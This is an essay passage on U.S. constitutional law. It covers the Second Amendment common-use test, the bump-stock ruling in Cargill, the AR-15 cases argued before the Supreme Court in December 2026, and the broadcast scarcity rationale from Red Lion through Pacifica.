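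The ownership figures give Breyer some support. In 2016 Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, treated about 200,000 stun guns in private hands as enough for common use. That same year the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Hollis v. Lynch* that 175,977 machine guns were too few. Later Fifth Circuit opinions, which the public defender Loui Itoh (2026) reprinted in *Wilson v. United States*, explain that the *Hollis* court distinguished the two weapons by their legal status. Stun guns were legal in 45 states, while 34 states banned machine guns outright and the rest restricted them heavily. Breyer had complained of this reliance on existing law. The more recent figure of 234,718 machine guns is higher than the number of stun guns, though there are doubts about how many of those machine guns still work.

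State laws are also only partly independent evidence that Americans reject machine guns. By the Tenth Circuit's tally, 12 states and the District of Columbia ban them, while 25 others ban only those that are illegal under federal law, so including those 25 to some extent counts the federal ban twice.

Courts have given three main answers. The weakest is in a Tenth Circuit footnote. The judges had no evidence of how many people would own machine guns if they had stayed legal, and they declined to guess. But the evidence is missing because of the challenged law, so courts can hardly expect a defendant to produce it.

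A second answer relies on the period before the law intervened in 1934. Machine guns had been on sale for about a decade by then and had become famous mostly as criminals' weapons. Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, uses this history in *United States v. Berger* (Bibas, 2026), where he says that governments may ban weapons "when they are commonly used principally for crime". This avoids the circularity, because the criminal use came before the ban. But a decade is a short time to judge by, and many states had already begun passing bans during it.

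The best answer is that a weapon's usefulness for self-defense doesn't depend on what the law allows. Bibas cites an Army field manual that tells soldiers to use automatic fire only when precision matters less, because the recoil "drastically" reduces the chance of hitting the target. In a house or on a street, the rounds that miss may hit somebody else. The Tenth Circuit similarly found no reason why a person defending a home would commonly need to fire more than a thousand rounds a minute. These judges consider what the gun can do instead of how many people own it, which brings rate of fire back into a test that *Heller* had based on popularity. Someone who reads the common-use test literally has reason to object.

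In *Bruen*, its 2022 decision on carrying handguns, the Court made its test a little more circular by accepting that a weapon once dangerous and unusual can gain protection by becoming common. Machine guns cannot gain protection this way because the 1986 law fixed the civilian supply.

### How a bump stock works

In *Cargill* the Court decided whether a rifle that fires almost as fast as a machine gun legally counts as one. The case concerned the wording of the statute, not the Constitution. The 1934 definition covers a gun that automatically fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". It also covers parts made to convert other guns into machine guns, so a "Glock switch", a small device that makes a pistol fire automatically, is itself legally a machine gun.

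Pulling the trigger of an AR-15 releases a spring-loaded hammer, which fires the cartridge. The rifle then ejects the empty case, loads a new round and pushes the hammer back. A catch called the disconnector holds the hammer until the shooter eases off the trigger, and only then can the gun fire again. A machine gun has an extra part, the auto sear, that releases the hammer each time a new round is ready while the shooter holds the trigger back.

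Bump firing gets around the catch without an auto sear. The recoil of each shot pushes the rifle backward, away from the shooter's finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the rifle forward, so the trigger bumps into the finger and the gun fires again. People can do this by using a belt loop to hold the finger still, but they can hardly aim. A bump stock makes it much easier by letting the rifle slide back and forth inside a plastic casing and giving the finger a ledge to rest on.

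ATF had concluded more than ten times that bump stocks were legal. In October 2017 a gunman using them fired on a concert in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding over 500. Bills to ban the devices failed in Congress, and in 2018 ATF reversed itself, ordering owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days. Michael Cargill surrendered two under protest and sued.

Six justices ruled for him. Justice Thomas read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement that sets off a shot. He reasoned that the trigger of a bump-stock rifle has to reset before every round, so each round needs its own function, and the device only shortens the time between them. He added that the firing was not automatic in any case, because the shooter must maintain the right forward pressure. He compared the rifle to the Ithaca Model 37, a pump-action shotgun that fires repeatedly if the shooter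 holds the trigger and keeps pumping. ATF agreed that the shotgun did not fire automatically.

ATF had argued that this reading would let people evade the machine-gun law. Thomas replied that the law still covered every traditional machine gun, and that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but had instead defined them by how the trigger functions.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that a "function of the trigger" is what the shooter does to start the gun firing, and that the majority was wrong to focus on how the gun's parts move afterward. A bump stock user pulls the trigger once and keeps pressing forward on the rifle, just as a soldier with an M16 pulls once and keeps pressing backward on the trigger. She had good historical evidence, because the president of the National Rifle Association had proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934 and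 used it to mean the same thing as a single pull. She warned that the majority's reading would make the law easy to evade.

The weak point in Sotomayor's argument is manual bump firing, which also produces continuous fire from one pull and steady pressure, yet everyone agreed that a bare AR-15 is not a machine gun. She replied that doing it by hand takes far more strength and skill. That is true, but it concerns the shooter's effort rather than how the trigger works. Thomas's opinion is stronger on the mechanics, while Sotomayor's is stronger on what Congress was trying to do. Alito came close to saying this in a short concurrence. He thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no real difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but that the text was clear and Congress could amend it.

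*Cargill* draws a sharp line at more than one shot per movement of the trigger, regardless of the rate of fire. A gun that fired two slow shots for each pull would be a machine gun, while one that fires 800 rounds a minute, with a single shot for each movement of the trigger, is not. A limit written in rounds per minute would also have problems, because one person can fire an AR-15 at 60 rounds a minute and another can fire the same rifle at 180. Congress would have to specify whose rate of fire to measure, and if it chose a skilled bump firer's, the limit would cover millions of ordinary rifles.

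### The ban in court since 2022

*Bruen* gave opponents of the 1986 ban a new argument, because it made history the test for gun laws, and the founding generation had no similar ban on a type of gun. One case seemed to prove them right for about a year. Police in Kansas had found an automatic rifle and a Glock switch in a car Tamori Morgan was riding in. In August 2024 a federal trial judge dismissed the charges against Morgan. The judge reasoned that the old laws on dangerous and unusual weapons punished people for how they carried or displayed them, while the modern statute punishes mere possession. *Court Rules Federal Machinegun Law Cannot Be Justified under Bruen* (2024), from the gun lobby group NRA-ILA, reported the ruling with evident approval.

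The Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back to the trial court. It held that Morgan had to show that law-abiding people commonly use such guns for self-defense, and that he had offered little or no evidence that they do.

Other appeals courts have also upheld the ban, though not always for the same reasons. *Berger*, decided in September 2026, arose after federal agents found thirteen automatic guns at the home of a decorated Navy veteran. The Third Circuit accepted that machine guns are "Arms" within the Second Amendment's text, so the government had to justify the ban, and the court found that it had. This brought the Third Circuit into line with the other circuits, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states,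 upheld the ban under its older precedent in a split decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban in Split Decision*.

The ban looks least secure in the Fifth Circuit. Jamaion Wilson used a pistol fitted with a switch to shoot and kill a man who had sold him a fake gun. A three-judge panel upheld his machine-gun conviction in January 2026 because *Hollis* bound it. In April the full court voted ten to seven not to rehear the case, but Judge Don Willett, who voted with the ten, called *Hollis* "dubious". He found it hard to see how a weapon with millions of registered examples could be unusual. But he had written in the panel opinion that guns held by the police and the military are irrelevant to common use, which rules out most of those millions. He thought Wilson's case was the wrong one for reconsidering *Hollis* because Wilson was challenging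 the whole statute. It also covers guns mounted on military aircraft, so Wilson would have had to show that the government could not ban even those. In July 2026 Itoh, Wilson's lawyer, asked the Supreme Court to review the case, in a petition that also attacks *Hollis*.

Willett and others on the court also doubt, apart from the Second Amendment, that Congress had the power to pass the 1986 law. Congress can make something a crime only under a power that the Constitution gives it, usually the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the law requires no proof that a gun ever crossed a state line. A gun club and three men who want to convert their own rifles into machine guns are now pressing this argument in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026). On November 4, the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against sending the case straight to the full court, so an ordinary panel, bound by a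 1997 precedent, will hear it first. If the club wins, states could still ban machine guns, and the ruling would not depend on how fast the guns fire or how many people own them.

The common-use test itself may change sooner. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear two Second Amendment cases about semiautomatic rifles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Second Amendment at the Supreme Court*. Americans own millions of these rifles.

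## Semiautomatic rifles and the AR-15 cases

Judges could uphold the machine-gun ban partly because so few people own machine guns, but AR-15s are common. *Three Reasons the U.S. Supreme Court Should Reaffirm that AR-15 Bans are Unconstitutional*, an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine *American Rifleman*, estimates that Americans own 20 to 25 million rifles of this type. If the Second Amendment protects whatever law-abiding people commonly own, bans on these rifles seem very likely to be struck down, and anyone defending a ban has to show that something besides common ownership counts.

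ArmaLite, a small-arms maker, developed the AR-15 in 1956, and the name became generic after the patent expired in 1977 and other companies began making versions, according to Sauer, Dhillon and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., put the number of AR-15s made since 1986 at about 1.6 million. That count and the later one don't cover exactly the same guns, but ownership has clearly grown roughly tenfold since then, while the rifle's rate of fire has hardly changed.

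### The exception for new technology

Before 2022, appeals courts generally tested rifle bans under intermediate scrutiny and upheld them. In 2011, for example, the D.C. Circuit accepted that AR-15s were in common use but upheld Washington, D.C.'s ban because it was likely to help control crime. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he saw no meaningful constitutional difference between semiautomatic rifles and the semiautomatic handguns that *Heller* had protected.

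*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) replaced that method. Six justices struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. Under Justice Thomas's majority opinion, if the Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Judges compare the law with old ones, asking how heavily and why each burdens armed self-defense. The old law must be a real analogue but need not be a "historical twin".

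Thomas added the qualification that cases involving "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes" may call for "a more nuanced approach". He did not say what that approach would be or how much technological change counts as dramatic. Two years later, in *United States v. Rahimi*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court had not meant to leave the law "trapped in amber", and told judges to look for the principles behind the old statutes.

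Whether the AR-15 is a dramatic change depends on the baseline. An ordinary shooter fires it about twenty times as fast as a soldier of 1791 fired a musket. But the Henry rifle of 1860 already held about fifteen rounds, and manufacturers were selling semiautomatic rifles by the first decade of the twentieth century. The AR-15 is a modest improvement on those guns. Kerr and Slobogin had the same trouble choosing a baseline in Fourth Amendment law, and *Bruen* gives judges no more guidance on the choice than they did.

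### How judges have used it

The clearest use of the phrase came in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025), on California's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Judge Susan Graber, writing for the majority of an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel, took the nuanced approach because she thought that mass shootings with modern magazines had no real counterpart at the founding. This let her compare California's law with statutes that look rather different, such as eighteenth-century limits on storing gunpowder and nineteenth-century bans on trap guns, which owners rigged to fire at whoever tripped a wire. She drew from them the principle that legislatures may forbid an especially dangerous use of weapons once it threatens innocent people, so long as they leave people able to defend themselves.

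Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned similarly for the Fourth Circuit in *Bianchi v. Brown* (2024), which upheld Maryland's rifle ban. He described a pattern in which inventors produce a weapon, criminals adopt it, and legislators then respond in proportion to the harm, as happened with Bowie knives and machine guns. He also refused to let manufacturers win constitutional protection by selling enough of a product before legislators could react.

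The Seventh Circuit's *Bevis v. City of Naperville* (2023), which concerned an Illinois law passed after a gunman attacked a parade in Highland Park, relied less on history. Judge Diane Wood thought the AR-15 was so similar to the M16 that it probably was not one of the "Arms" in the Second Amendment's text. The two rifles share a basic design and fire the same ammunition at about the same speed. This reasoning is probably now the hardest to defend. As Sauer and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court described arms as "implements used for offense or defense" in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), a case about carrying guns on private property. It is hard to see how a rifle could fall outside that description.

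Dissenting judges answered that the Supreme Court had already done the historical comparison in *Heller*. They read the tradition as letting governments ban weapons that are both dangerous and unusual, and argued that a rifle can't be unusual when millions are in ordinary homes. Judge Julius Richardson made this argument at length in *Bianchi*. Others attacked the comparisons themselves, since most of the old laws limited how people carried or stored a weapon and few made it a crime to keep one at home. This is the challengers' strongest historical point, because a law against leaving a gun wired to a door is weak evidence about whether a state may ban the gun itself.

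Judge Lawrence VanDyke's dissent in *Duncan* came with a video of him handling pistols in his chambers. The majority had called a large magazine an accessory instead of an arm. VanDyke wanted to show that owners can swap nearly every part of a gun, that most replacements make it work better, and that the majority's reasoning would therefore let a state ban one improvement after another until little was left.

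Courts have nonetheless continued to uphold the bans. The First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's magazine ban, partly because people defending themselves almost never fire more than ten shots. Cruise (2026) reports in *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case* that in July 2026 a divided Seventh Circuit panel reversed a trial judge who had struck down the Illinois law after a four-day trial. Chief Judge Michael Brennan dissented, as he had in *Bevis*, writing that the people have "overwhelmingly chosen the AR-15 rifle".

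### Putting lethality into numbers

If judges let legislatures ban guns for being too deadly, a way to measure how deadly a gun is would help. The measure usually proposed is the Theoretical Lethality Index, built in the 1960s by the research group of Trevor Dupuy, a retired U.S. Army colonel and military historian, to compare weapons from the sword to the hydrogen bomb. Darrell Miller, a law professor, and Jennifer Tucker, a historian, brought it into the legal debate in *Common Use, Lineage, and Lethality* (2022). They argued that courts had relied too much on a gun's popularity and its descent from a founding-era gun, and had neglected how much more damage it can do.

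Dupuy's score is a product of six numbers:

score = rate of fire per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The score is the product of several factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the score. But the range factor rises slowly with range. In its basic form, it is one plus the square root of the effective range in kilometers, so a gun effective at 100 meters gets 1.32 and one effective at 500 meters gets 1.71. Five times the range adds only 30 percent to the score. Differences in small arms' scores therefore come mostly from rate of fire.

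Dupuy's best-known table does not include the AR-15. One way to estimate its place in the table is to start from the 1903 Springfield, a bolt-action army rifle with a similar effective range, and change only the rate of fire. A trained soldier could aim and fire a bolt-action rifle about 15 times a minute. The AR-15 rows below are rough calculations using three different rates.

| Weapon | Score | Multiple of the musket |
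|---|---|---|
| Flintlock musket, 18th century | 43 | 1 |
| Muzzle-loading rifle, early 19th century | 36 | 0.8 |
| Rifle with conical bullet, mid-19th century | 102 | 2.4 |
| Springfield bolt-action rifle, 1903 | 495 | 12 |
| AR-15 at 15 rounds a minute | about 500 | 12 |
| AR-15 at 60 rounds a minute | about 2,000 | 46 |
| AR-15 at 180 rounds a minute | about 6,000 | 140 |
| Machine gun, Second World War | 4,973 | 116 |

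The lowest AR-15 figure is a reasonable one. The Army puts the sustained rate of the M16, which has much the same barrel, at about 12 to 15 rounds a minute, because the barrel overheats if a soldier fires faster for long. Dupuy's index counts an hour of fire, so 15 rounds a minute is arguably the right rate to use. At that rate, the index rates both the AR-15 and the M16 as no deadlier than a rifle from 1903. At the rate a professional sport shooter can reach for a few seconds, it rates the AR-15 as deadlier than a machine gun. Because the result depends so heavily on the assumed rate of fire, the index won't settle many lawsuits.

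Dupuy was studying armies, and his score assumes soldiers packed closely together in the open under steady fire. Soldiers spread out as weapons improved. Dupuy estimated that they stood about 3,000 times more thinly in the Second World War than in antiquity, and he had to divide the score by that factor to approximate a battlefield. The score may suit the gun cases better than it suits war, since people at a concert or in a classroom are crowded together and have no reason to disperse beforehand. But a mass shooting lasts minutes and a burglary seconds, so an hourly rate fits neither.

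The ranking also places an early rifle below a musket because the rifle took longer to load, although it was far more accurate. The index barely accounts for the severe tissue damage caused by the AR-15's fast, light bullets, which is what states now stress most about the gun. A heavy musket ball also disables the person it hits, so the two guns score similarly on the factor for disabling hits.

A better index would still leave two legal difficulties. First, a semiautomatic pistol would also score far above a musket, and the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects pistols. Second, the features that raise a gun's score help a homeowner defending himself as much as they help a murderer. The argument in court is over who will mostly use the gun and for what, which a lethality index doesn't measure.

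### What the right is supposed to hold constant

To apply equilibrium-adjustment to guns, judges must first choose which old balance to restore. The Duke Center for Firearms Law adds that the starting point may not fit the modern country, since a "Year Zero" for weapons might include no standing army and certainly no nuclear bombs.

Suppose the right guarantees a fixed amount of defensive power, enough to stop an attacker. Lucy Allen, an expert witness for California, reviewed reports of people who had used guns in self-defense and found that they fired about two shots on average. By that measure, a ten-round magazine is ample. In rare cases, though, someone needs many more rounds, and attackers are better armed than they were in 1791. Defenders have gained from the same inventions as attackers, so it isn't obvious that courts need to adjust anything. This baseline would comfortably protect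 handguns, while protection for the AR-15 would depend on how often a rifle helps in self-defense.

If the right is instead meant to preserve a fixed balance between citizen and state, so that the people can resist their government, it should grow as the government's weapons improve and cover at least the AR-15. At the Seventh Circuit argument over the Illinois law, Judge Wood objected that the challengers' position would make sense only if the country still relied on militias and had no professional army, Courthouse News reported. She is right that the founders' balance with the army is gone, and no rifle would restore it against an air force. The balance with the police is easier to defend, because many departments issue AR-15-style rifles to ordinary patrol officers.

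The last possibility is that the right covers whatever weapons people buy. This is the closest to what *Heller* says, but I doubt Kerr would call it equilibrium-adjustment, since it doesn't restore an earlier balance.

The level of protection follows sales. AR-15 ownership, for example, rose about tenfold over fifteen years, which made the case for protecting the rifle much stronger even though the rifle stayed the same.

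### The two cases

*Viramontes v. Cook County* is a challenge to a 1993 ordinance passed by the county, which includes Chicago. *Grant v. Higgins* concerns Connecticut, which first restricted such rifles in 1993 and tightened its law after a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Both laws ban "assault weapons", defined partly by a list of models and partly by features such as the type of grip and stock. Connecticut lets people keep some guns they owned before its ban. The Seventh Circuit upheld the county's ordinance because *Bevis* was binding precedent. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, assumed that AR-15s are arms but thought Connecticut could probably ban them as especially dangerous and of limited use for self-defense. All three judges on that panel also agreed, in a concurrence, that the common-use test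 lacks historical support.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review *Bianchi*, though Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Court should take up the issue within a term or two and that the challengers had a strong argument. According to its docket, the Court then listed the *Viramontes* petition for 22 private conferences before granting it on June 30, 2026.

The Supreme Court justices also chose between two versions of the question. The one in *Grant v. Higgins* (2026) described the rifles as "in common use for lawful purposes", which would have assumed much of what the challengers needed to prove. The justices agreed to decide only the one in *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles. They may simply have preferred the shorter wording, but the choice leaves them free to reject the common-use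 test.

The Court may dismiss one of the two cases as moot. On October 29 Cutberto Viramontes asked to leave the lawsuit, without giving a reason. Cook County argued that this made the case moot, because the remaining individual challenger, Christopher Khaya, wanted a different rifle, an IMI Galil. The challengers replied that Khaya also wants an AR-15-type rifle and that the question before the Court covers "similar" rifles anyway. The Court let Viramontes withdraw, and the case became *Khaya v. Cook County*. *Supreme Court punts on effort to dismiss 'assault weapons' case* (Birle, 2026) reports that the Court put off the mootness question until after the argument. Cruise notes that the dispute doesn't affect the Connecticut case, so the justices can decide the main question either way.

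### The argument on December 2

Peter Patterson, for the challengers, called the case a "straightforward application" of *Heller*. He argued that no government may ban these rifles because Americans own millions of them for lawful purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, a former solicitor general who defended both laws, asked the justices to drop that test. According to Reason, she wanted legislatures to be able to ban any "unusually dangerous" weapon, however popular, if its technical capabilities make it "an outlier compared to other arms". She pointed to the AR-15's greater range and "wounding capacity" compared with handguns (Bragg 2026, *Supreme Court asks*).

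One side measured the number of owners, and the other measured capability. Prelogar's test is the only one in the case under which a large enough improvement in a weapon would by itself change its legal status.

The federal government sided with the challengers but offered a different way of applying the test. In their brief, Solicitor General D. John Sauer and colleagues argued that judges should look mainly at how legislatures have treated a weapon. Under this approach, a weapon is probably in common use if it has long been legal nearly everywhere, and there is strong evidence that it isn't if Congress and a large majority of states have long banned or severely restricted it. AR-15s are legal under federal law and in 40 states.

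This would spare judges from counting guns, and it explains why machine guns aren't protected. But it builds the circularity Breyer objected to into the rule, because past legislation would determine what later legislation may do. A state could not be the first to ban a new weapon, since its ban would fail until most other states had joined it. The brief also says little about Congress's ban on the sale of many new semiautomatic rifles from 1994 to 2004, which is awkward for its account of the history.

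Chief Justice Roberts said that the common-use idea "doesn't seem to make much sense", according to Cruise, whose newsletter summarizes other reporters' accounts. In *Supreme Court Hears Major Second Amendment Challenges to AR-15 Bans*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Chastain (2026) also reports that Roberts challenged the standard. Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg (2026), who support the challengers, concede in *Viramontes v. Cook County*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, that lower courts have struggled to work out what "common use" means.

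Roberts's doubt is consistent with his vote five months earlier in *Chatrie*, where he joined Kagan's opinion refusing to make a constitutional right depend on what share of people had turned on a phone feature. But Kavanaugh also joined that opinion, and he seems untroubled by relying on the number of rifles.

Kagan renewed Breyer's objection on December 2. Under the challengers' test, she said, a weapon's constitutional status would depend on how fast governments act. She thought it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology because of its "super dangerous qualities", and asked about grenade launchers. According to Gooding (2026), in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*, Sauer answered that a weapon has to be in common use for lawful purposes. That requirement excludes grenade launchers today, but it doesn't resolve her point about timing.

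Connecticut's experience strengthens Kagan's point. The state banned the rifles in 1993, when they were much less common, but acting early didn't help because people in other states kept buying them and the common-use test counts owners nationwide. Acting early protects a ban only when the legislature can act for the whole country, as Congress did with machine guns.

Justice Barrett pressed both sides. She told Patterson that his position would "leave the legislature without a lot of options" on mass shootings, which he had conceded were a problem. He suggested that some measures might survive, including red-flag laws (which let a judge take guns from someone who seems dangerous), limits on carrying and perhaps bans in schools. She then told Prelogar that she had a line-drawing problem, because every reason for calling the AR-15 dangerous and unusual would "translate right over to semiautomatic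 handguns". Kavanaugh made this point in 2011, and it is the hardest one for the states to answer. A semiautomatic pistol fires as fast as the shooter can pull the trigger, just as the rifle does, and its magazine can hold as many rounds. The two guns do differ in range and in the damage each bullet does, but these are differences of degree, and Prelogar needs one that justifies both a total ban on the rifle and a constitutional right to the pistol.

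Both sides can find support in the crime figures, depending on which crimes they count. Bragg reports that rifles of all kinds were involved in 3 percent of gun murders and non-negligent manslaughters in 2024, against 53 percent for handguns (many of the remaining cases record no gun type). But assault weapons were present in roughly 30 percent of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. A rifle ban therefore makes considerably more sense as a response to mass shootings than to ordinary murders, which involve handguns far more often.

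Barrett also asked about strict regulation in place of outright bans, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court appears divided over AR-15 bans* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. A ruling along those lines would let states gradually ask more of buyers as weapons become more dangerous, through training requirements, waiting periods or higher age limits. Courts would no longer have to classify each gun as either protected or unprotected. It is not known whether Barrett favors this approach or whether five justices would support it.

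Observers disagreed about how the justices were likely to vote. Reason thought that at least five, including Barrett, leaned toward striking down the bans. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, thought that Barrett and Roberts seemed unwilling to embrace the challengers' arguments. Reason's writer and Ford both have strong views on guns, and each saw some encouraging signs for his own side. There is less dispute that Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh have all signaled sympathy for the challengers, who would then need either Roberts or Barrett. The Court should decide by the summer of 2027.

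The scope of the ruling may matter as much as who wins. Kris Brown, president of the gun-control group Brady, told Bragg that a narrow ruling could protect AR-15s because they are so popular and leave other restrictions alone, while a broader one could endanger limits on magazines. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026) still listed *Duncan* and a magazine case from Washington State as pending petitions in late July.

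## Radio and television broadcasting

Because only a few people could have a radio station, the Supreme Court let the government make station owners share their airtime, although it may not make newspapers share their pages. The Court has kept that rule even though Americans now have far more to watch and hear.

### Movies

In 1913 Ohio created a board of censors to approve films before anyone could show them in the state. A distributor sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The Court called film exhibition a business run for profit and no part of the press, and thought movies "capable of evil", especially because they were attractive. It was interpreting the free-speech clause of Ohio's constitution, since it had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states, but its reasoning denied films protection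 under both. *What shocked the censors!*, a 1933 pamphlet on film censorship, still quoted the Court's description of film.

By then films had sound, and tens of millions of people went every week, so any objection based on the power of film had become much stronger. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), more than half a century after films first drew paying audiences, the Court nevertheless reversed its position in a single decision. New York had withdrawn permission to show Roberto Rossellini's "The Miracle" because it considered the film sacrilegious. The justices held that the First Amendment covers movies, that making a profit does not remove this protection (publishers do it too), and that a capacity for evil might justify some controls but not leaving a whole medium unprotected.

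The Court qualified its ruling in *Burstyn* by noting that each method of expression "tends to present its own peculiar problems". Seventeen years later it cited that page when it gave broadcasters less freedom than newspapers.

### Too many stations

Radio's distinctive problem was interference. A receiver picks out a station by its frequency, so if two transmitters in the same area use the same frequency, the listener hears both at once, or a whistle. At night AM signals can travel hundreds of miles, so even distant stations can interfere with each other.

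By the mid-1920s the government had set aside 96 channels for broadcasting, and almost 600 stations were using them. A 1912 law required stations to have a license, but the courts held that it gave the secretary of commerce, Herbert Hoover, no power to refuse one. In 1926 he lost a case against Zenith, a radio manufacturer that had moved to a frequency he had not authorized. He then asked the industry to regulate itself, with little success. Almost 200 more stations went on the air in the roughly seven months before Congress acted, on whatever frequencies they chose.

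The Radio Act of 1927 set up a commission to assign frequencies for limited terms to applicants who would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934. From the start, the law required a station that gave airtime to one candidate for office to offer equal time to the others. Regulators gradually went further, developing the fairness doctrine, which required every station to cover public issues and present opposing views fairly.

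In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the networks challenged FCC rules that limited their control over local stations' schedules. Justice Felix Frankfurter upheld the rules and dealt briefly with the free-speech objection. He reasoned that because radio "inherently is not available to all", the government may choose among applicants and may consider more than engineering in choosing among them.

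### Fred Cook's reply

The leading case began in November 1964, when WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station, carried a fifteen-minute program by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis told listeners that a newspaper had fired the journalist Fred Cook for making false charges, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and written a book to "smear and destroy" Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

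Cook's request was probably less spontaneous than the justices knew. Lisa Zycherman (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action*, cites evidence that the White House and the Democratic National Committee were running a campaign to harass right-wing stations with fairness complaints. The Nixon administration later used the same method against broadcasters it disliked.

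While the case was going on, the FCC wrote general rules requiring stations to offer a reply to anyone they attacked personally during a discussion of a public issue, and to candidates whom they opposed in editorials. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the justices upheld both the order and the rules without dissent. Justice Byron White's opinion gives the scarcity rationale in its fullest form:

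1. Stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so somebody must keep most would-be broadcasters off the air.
2. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies. White imagined 100 applicants for 10 frequencies.
3. The government therefore has to choose, and the 90 it turns away have lost no First Amendment right.
4. The 10 it picks have no better constitutional claim than the 90, because they hold their frequencies only by the government's grant.
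5. The government may therefore treat the 10 as trustees for everyone else, and make them let other people speak.

The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing who broadcasts to supervising what they broadcast. A city has to ration parade permits because two parades can't use one street at once, but that doesn't entitle it to edit the banners. White answered that the government could have split each frequency among several users by the hour, which would take more from a station than an occasional reply does. This is only partly convincing. A timetable would apply whatever the station aired, whereas the reply rules applied only after it had aired something controversial, so a cautious owner could escape them by avoiding controversy.

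White saw that danger but thought it speculative. If the rules turned out to reduce coverage of public issues, he wrote, "there will be time enough to reconsider". Rehnquist used much the same words about mass surveillance in the 1983 beeper case.

### Newspapers and dirty words

Florida had a similar rule for newspapers, a 1913 law that gave any candidate attacked by a paper the right to a free reply. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald*. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the government may not tell editors what to print, and that editors with a duty to print replies might well avoid controversy. White had called that effect speculative five years earlier in *Red Lion*, which Burger did not mention.

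Newspapers were scarcer than broadcast stations. The country had about 1,750 daily papers and more than 7,000 radio and television stations, and few cities still had competing dailies. Burger discussed this concentration and held that it made no difference. The cases therefore differ in the cause of the scarcity. Newspapers had few rivals because presses and delivery trucks were expensive, while stations had few because the government kept others off the air. White had declined to decide whether economic scarcity alone would be enough to justify regulating broadcasters, but it plainly was not enough for newspapers.

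The Court soon gave another reason for treating broadcasting differently. One afternoon in 1973, the New York radio station WBAI played a George Carlin routine about the words nobody may say on the air. A man complained that he had heard it while driving with his young son, and the FCC put a warning in the station's file. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on broadcasting's "uniquely pervasive presence". He reasoned that broadcasts enter the home uninvited, that listeners who tune in partway through miss any warning, and that even children too young to read can hear them.

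As stations multiply, the scarcity of frequencies seems a weaker reason to regulate broadcast content, but the pervasiveness of broadcasting becomes a stronger one as sets spread to kitchens and cars. A government that wants to regulate content can therefore use one reason or the other at almost any stage of the technology.

### The numbers

These are approximate counts of full-power stations.

| Year | Radio | Television | Total |
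|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| 1969 | 6,600 | 800 | 7,400 |
| 1985 | 9,800 | 1,200 | 11,000 |
| 2026 | 15,500 | 1,800 | 17,300 |

The number of stations rose about tenfold between the Radio Act and *Red Lion* and has a little more than doubled since. If the scarcity rationale depended on the number of stations, it should already have been in doubt when Justice White set it out in that opinion.

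The broadcasters argued that channels were no longer scarce. FCC figures for August 1968, which White put in a footnote, gave them some support. In the hundred largest television markets, stations or applicants had taken all 264 commercial channels in the VHF band, the one most viewers watched, but 84 of the 297 commercial channels in the newer UHF band were free. White replied that police radios, aircraft and five million citizens' band transmitters were also competing for the spectrum. He added that existing stations owed their head start to the government's original choice, so some room for newcomers did not free them from their duties. That answer would work just as well today, because opening new channels doesn't remove the head start.

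The economist Ronald Coase had already raised a deeper objection in his 1959 article "The Federal Communications Commission". He pointed out that nearly everything people use is scarce, because they want more of it than exists. Land, steel and labor are scarce, but nobody concludes that the government must allocate them according to the public interest. Coase blamed the chaos of the 1920s on a lack of property rights. If nobody owned land, farmers would trample one another's crops, and the remedy would be ownership and a price. He proposed selling frequencies, and one FCC commissioner asked whether the proposal was a joke.

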